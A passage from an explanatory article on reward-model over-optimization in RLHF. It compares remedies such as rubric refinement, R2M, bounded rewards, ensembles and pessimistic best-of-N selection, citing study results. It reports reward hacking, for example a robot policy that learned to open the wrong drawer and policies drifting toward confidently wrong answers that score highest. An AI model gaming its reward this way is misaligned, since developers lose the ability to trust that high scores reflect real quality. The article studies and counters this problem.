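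The drawer result also held on a physical robot. Training with Robometer raised the robot's success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

Stronger optimization can turn this mixed result into a decline. In a more restricted version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined how the robot moved. With one training method, the policy settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell in both runs. Across both tasks, two reward models and two training methods, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 restricted runs. Such increases are probably less common in ordinary use, because every scene in these tests contained a tempting wrong object.

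## What reduces error among the best responses, or the harm it does?

Developers can train a reward model to rank good responses more accurately, or limit how strongly the policy relies on the highest scores. The most direct evidence of better ranking comes from rubrics refined by comparing strong responses, which improve accuracy modestly. Limiting reliance on high scores helps a lot when bad responses score highest, but it helps little when the reward model's only error is ranking good responses in the wrong order.

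### Retraining on the latest policy's responses

The oldest remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. In the equal-size test described earlier, replacing some older comparisons with newer ones produced a better policy.

Retraining gives the reward model many more pairs of excellent responses. Suppose training raises the share of responses that are excellent by the base policy's standard from 1% to 30%. Both responses are then excellent in 9% of random pairs, up from 0.01%. But pairs from the new policy's own top 1% are as rare as pairs from the old policy's top 1% were. The shortage moves to a higher level of quality, so developers have to keep retraining.

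*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this loop effective but expensive and time-consuming, because people have to label new responses in every round. Many developers now use AI labels instead. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe that replaces the human labelers with a preference model trained on a varied set of public comparisons. They chose this design because open-source groups can rarely afford human feedback during training. They reported results that matched the best open models of the time.

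Replacing the labelers with a model makes each round cheap but solves only the coverage problem. The new pairs contain better responses, but the model that labels them was trained on older data. If that model can't reliably rank excellent responses, the retrained reward model will learn its mistakes.

### Rubrics refined by comparing strong responses

Zhang and colleagues improved their rubrics by looking for differences between strong responses that the rubrics scored equally. For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

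1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Stronger models than the policy write a pool of candidate responses.
3. A language model scores every candidate with the current rubric, and the two highest-scoring candidates become the comparison pair.
4. GPT-4.1 reads the pair and the rubric, works out how the two responses differ, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria to separate them.
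5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the new rubric.

In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, called it an emergency and scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another for naming other nerves the clot could affect. Only one response met them, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

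To test whether the candidates' quality matters, the team compared pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a good model, with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a better one. They also tried a pool of 16 responses, each from a different leading model. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics. The first two columns of figures below show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs from a strong model and a weak one. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

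| Responses used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One Flash-Lite pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One Pro pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four Pro pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
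| Four pairs from the mixed pool | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Refinement with four Pro pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on strong pairs, the pairs Zhang and colleagues were targeting, and by 2.7 points on weak ones. The pattern was similar on finance prompts, where the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6% with the mixed pool.

Accuracy on strong pairs stayed below 50% because ties still counted as errors. This also makes the improvement hard to interpret. If a new criterion broke ties at random in 18% of the pairs, it would be right in half of them, which would raise measured accuracy by about 9 points without improving judgment. The win rates are evidence against this explanation, since random tie-breaking would give the policy nothing useful to learn.

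GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained policies. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that disagreement between two judges would not obscure the effect of the candidates, but the win rates may partly reflect the policy having learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent test because experts curated its criteria. The score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351, compared with 0.304 when using a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 5,000 pairs of the policy's own responses.

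Better rubrics delayed over-optimization in longer training runs on the medical and finance prompts but did not prevent it. Policies trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early, and their win rates and benchmark scores then fell quickly. Policies trained with rubrics refined on four pairs from the mixed pool maintained their performance for much longer and declined only late in training.

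The two kinds of candidate led to somewhat different changes. Flash-Lite pairs accounted for 67% of the changes that corrected plain errors in the medical rubrics, while Pro pairs accounted for 56% of those that split a complex criterion into parts. Most types of change were divided more evenly between the two.

Refinement requires responses from models stronger than the policy, and a company training the strongest available model has no stronger model to use. Zhang and colleagues mention that better responses could also come from rewriting or from giving a model more time to think. The method also requires a lot of grading. With 5,000 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and two passes through the data, a grading model has to check about 160,000 responses, each against a rubric specific to its prompt. One of the two general prompt sets left out creative writing and kept only prompts for which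 one response could be objectively better, so the results may not carry over to tasks where quality is a matter of taste.

A policy trained simply to imitate two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt won 35.9% of comparisons on the general prompts, more than the policy trained with unrefined rubrics. The policy trained with the best rubrics beat the imitation policy by about 4 points on the general prompts and about 9 on the medical prompts.

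### Updating the reward model from the policy's internal states

An alternative is to update the reward model during training without any new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called R2M. As the policy processes text, its last layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word or word fragment. R2M passes these hidden states to the reward model through a small added module, which combines them with the reward model's own summary of the response. The hidden states get little weight at first and more as training proceeds.

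After each policy update, R2M trains only the reward model's added module and final scoring layer. For each prompt, it applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest, treating the higher-scoring one as the winner. The scores of responses to the same prompt tend to become nearly identical late in training, so a second term in the loss increases the differences among them.

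The team started from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and trained two policies on general prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses.

| Reward model used in training | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| Trained further on labeled comparisons beforehand | 22.9% | 31.5% |
| Scoring layer updated, without hidden states | 23.5% | 32.0% |
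| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% |

The hidden states clearly contributed. When the team replaced them with random noise in a similar experiment with the Llama policy, the win rate fell from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. The method added little computation, because most of the reward model stayed frozen and the policy computes its hidden states anyway.

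These results do not show that R2M ranks excellent responses better. The accuracy figures cover pairs of every quality, and each training pair sets the highest-scoring response against the lowest-scoring one. The labels also come from the reward model's own scores. In the sky example, R2M would pair D, the confident wrong answer that scores highest, with E, the off-topic answer, and train the reward model to keep scoring D above E. The contrast term may make this worse. It standardizes the scores before measuring how uneven they are, so it is lowest when one response scores far above all the others, whether or not that response deserves to.

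Labeling by the model's own scores can also worsen results in practice. On a summarization task, updating the scoring layer without hidden states lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%.

### Bounded rewards

The remaining methods try to limit the harm from wrong high scores rather than correct them. Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward, replaces the raw reward with the preference score described earlier, which compares each response with a reference response. This score levels off as it approaches its maximum of 1. Raising the reward gap over the reference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the preference score, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. The policy therefore has little to gain from extreme rewards, which at some point stop tracking quality.

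In the sky example, training on raw scores with β = 0.2 made D 86% of the output and lowered true reward to −0.50. Training on preference scores with the same β, using the base policy's five responses as references, would make D 39% of the output and give a true reward of 1.09. Raising β to 1 with the raw scores had almost the same effect, so in this case shaping the reward is much like strengthening the KL penalty.

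Training on raw scores and training on preference scores differ more when a score is extreme. If the reward model gave D a score of 10, training on raw scores with β = 1 would make D 99.9% of the output. With preference scores and β = 0.2, D would make up 70%. The policy would still give the wrong answer most of the time, because the preference score ranks the responses in the same order as the raw score. For the same reason, using preference scores has no effect on best-of-N sampling.

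Fu and colleagues compared the preference score with other ways of processing the reward, each after one pass through the training data. The win rates are against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Raw reward, clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
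| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Raw reward, rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Preference score | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping may have failed because its ceiling rose with the average reward, so the policy could always get a higher score. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw reward did reduce over-optimization in another run.

The raw reward did so badly partly because the KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In a separate comparison, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. A developer who already uses a stronger penalty may therefore gain less from the preference score than the table shows.

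The benefit also depended on the policy and the training method. With raw rewards, Gemma2-9B's win rate eventually fell to zero and Llama 3.1 8B's collapsed, while preference scores kept both stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. The gain was smaller with a training method that has no critic (a second network that predicts future reward). Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that bounded rewards help mainly by making the critic easier to train.

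Preference scores hardly improved the best checkpoint of a run, but they kept performance near its peak for longer, so a developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The method adds little overhead, since one reference response per prompt was enough.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, usually by taking the average or the lowest score. Ensembles are meant to help when one model overrates a response and the others score it more reasonably. Thomas Coste and Jacob Eisenstein, each with colleagues, tested them in 2023. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for over-optimization. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining over-optimization to errors that the models share.

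The arithmetic shows how quickly shared errors limit the benefit. If each of k reward models has an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score's error is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k).

The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first does not. The noisy scorer simulated earlier had an error variance of 1 and got an average true reward of 1.77 when choosing from 100 responses. Averaging five such scorers with independent errors would raise that to 2.29. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five scorers would reach 1.98, and an unlimited number would reach only 2.05.

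Taking the lowest score has the same limitation. If every member scores a polished wrong answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance, the wrong answer's lowest score will also be higher. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such mistakes, because their training data lack the same kinds of response.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. The five reward models in the table above used different learning rates and random seeds, and a method called WARM averaged their weights into one network. Training still took five times as much computation as for a single model, but scoring a response took no more. Huang, Xia and colleagues describe other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single reward model's internal representation of a response. Neither approach adds information that the training data lacked.

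### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-N sampling relies more on the highest scores as N grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, designed a selection rule that sets its caution separately from the number of samples. Given N scored responses, the rule finds a threshold λ at which the weights

weight = max(0, (predicted reward − λ) / β)

average to 1. A response below the threshold has no chance of selection, and above it the chance rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold. The rule then considers the responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one.

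With β = 1, the threshold in the sky example is 1.0. The rule would choose A 20% of the time, B 28%, C 16%, D 36% and E never. The average true reward would be 1.29, compared with 0.92 for the base policy and −1.0 for best-of-N with a very large N.

A straight-line weight limits how much more common a response can become than it is under the base policy. If β is a twentieth of the range of the reward, the limit is about 20 times. A flawed response that the base policy gives once in a million samples would then appear at most about once in 50,000, however many samples the developer drew. Best-of-N with a million samples would return that response 63% of the time if it had the highest score.

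Huang, Block and colleagues also proved guarantees for both rules. Let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on the base policy's responses, and let C be the coverage coefficient, here an average of the ratio between the target policy's probabilities and the base policy's. Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the target policy is at most

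best-of-N: C / N + √N × ε

pessimistic selection with a well-chosen β: √C × ε.

As N grows, the first term for best-of-N falls because the samples are more likely to include a good response, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are about 0.1 when N = 100. The limit for pessimistic selection is about 0.03, and no rule using the same samples and scores can guarantee much better.

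The researchers drew 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and scored them with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with choosing an answer at random, on grade-school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
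| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimistic selection clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N did harm. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. With a third test of multiple-choice questions included, pessimistic selection did better than best-of-N in 8 of 12 cases and less than one point worse in the other four. However, the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which might have done better with fewer samples.

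The theory predicts small differences on problems like these because, when all correct answers are equally good, best-of-N with a well-chosen N already has nearly the best possible guarantee. Pessimistic selection should have a larger advantage where quality varies by degree, as it does among good responses, but the main experiments did not test that. It needs more samples to reach its guarantee than best-of-N does at its best N, roughly 300 compared with 100 when C = 10 and ε = 0.01. A developer also needs some labeled answers to choose β.

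### Adjusting caution to each prompt

A fixed level of caution will be too high for some prompts and too low for others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set it separately for each prompt from the pattern of its highest scores. After scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, their method takes roughly the top √N of them and calculates

κ = average of ln[(1 − next score below the group) / (1 − score)].

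This number is large when the top scores spread out toward the maximum and small when they bunch together. For top scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.82, with 0.80 next, κ is 0.36. For 0.810, 0.805 and 0.802, it is 0.03. The method converts κ into a setting between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀).

The chance of selecting a response rises exponentially with its score at α = 1, as it does under a KL penalty, and linearly at α = 2. With κ₀ = 0.1, the first set of scores gives α = 1.78 and the second gives 1.22, so the method is more cautious when scores spread out toward the maximum.

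Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, Best-of-N often improved at first and then got worse. Pessimistic selection avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than pessimistic selection and mostly kept them.

Part of that advantage may come from how they define pessimistic selection. Their version gives each response a weight that increases linearly with its score, starting at zero or above, with no threshold. A response with a perfect score is then at most twice as likely to be selected as one with half that score. Mediocre responses therefore still make up a substantial share of selections, whereas the rule by Huang, Block and colleagues can exclude them.

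A more basic problem is that the pattern of scores doesn't show whether the scores are right. High scores may spread out because the reward model has made large errors or because a few responses are excellent. In *Whether or Where?*, which examines checkable answers, the spread of the top scores did not predict where limiting N would help (its AUC was 0.355, compared with 0.5 for guessing). That measure of spread differs from κ but uses the same kind of information.

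The setting for κ₀ in Best-of-Tails also makes the method quite cautious. In the tests, κ₀ was usually the median of κ across prompts, which puts half of the prompts above α = 1.5 even if the reward model makes no errors. With fewer than about 50 samples, κ also becomes unreliable. The method's advantage is that it requires no labeled answers for individual prompts and adds almost no computation beyond generating the samples.

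### Limiting the number of samples

If a developer has labeled answers, the simplest protection is to stop drawing samples before quality declines. *Whether or Where?* tests this on the 65 combinations of task and reward model described earlier. For each combination, the procedure uses half the prompts to check whether the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 are less accurate than average. If they are, it picks the N that gave the highest accuracy on those prompts; otherwise it leaves N at 32. It then measures the result on the other half and repeats the process with the halves swapped.

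The comparison is with soft selection, which picks randomly from all 32 responses but favors higher-ranked ones. The figures are gains in the share of correct answers over ordinary best-of-32.

| Method | Six combinations with a bad top | All 65 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on N | 0.0924 | 0.0085 |
| Soft selection | 0.0916 | 0.0068 |

The two methods were almost equally good on the six bad combinations, which were all in programming. Best-of-32 had lost an average of 9.3 percentage points compared with the best N, and the limit recovered nearly all of that loss. For four of the six reward models, the best N was 1, so in most cases the remedy was to stop using the reward model.

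Soft selection's gains on the six bad combinations would contribute 0.0085 to the overall average, but its overall gain was only 0.0068. It must therefore have lost about 0.2 percentage points on average on the other 59 combinations, because it sometimes passed over a correct answer that the reward model had scored highest. The limit on N avoided most of this loss by leaving sound reward models alone. The difference between the two methods' overall gains is small enough to be due to chance.

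To set a limit on N, a developer needs correct labels for answers from the same policy, on the same task, scored by the same reward model. Programs can supply these labels for code and mathematics, but for advice or essays the developer would need careful human judgments.

### Better ranking or less reliance

Which approach helps more depends on the kind of error. The faulty scorers from the earlier example, where true reward is uniform between 0 and 1, show the difference under best-of-N sampling:

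| Error | True reward at N = 100 | With the best choice of N | With the error corrected, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst hundredth scored highest | 0.366 | 0.823 | 0.990 |
| Top tenth reversed | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.990 |
| Top tenth in random order | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.990 |

Limiting N recovers almost three quarters of the loss when the worst responses score highest, and a fifth when the reward model reverses the order of the good responses. When the model can't tell good responses apart, true reward never declines as N grows, so limiting N doesn't help, and only better ranking can produce the missing improvement.

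Ranking the best responses more accurately requires a judge who can tell good responses from excellent ones. In the earlier simulation, ordering two typical responses from the top tenth took about 90 ordinary labels, so collecting more quick judgments is an inefficient way to improve the ranking. Rubrics replace one hard comparison with several easier questions, such as whether a response recommends urgent imaging. But a person or model still has to know that imaging matters, and if the policy already writes better answers than its judges, there may be no one who can write that criterion.
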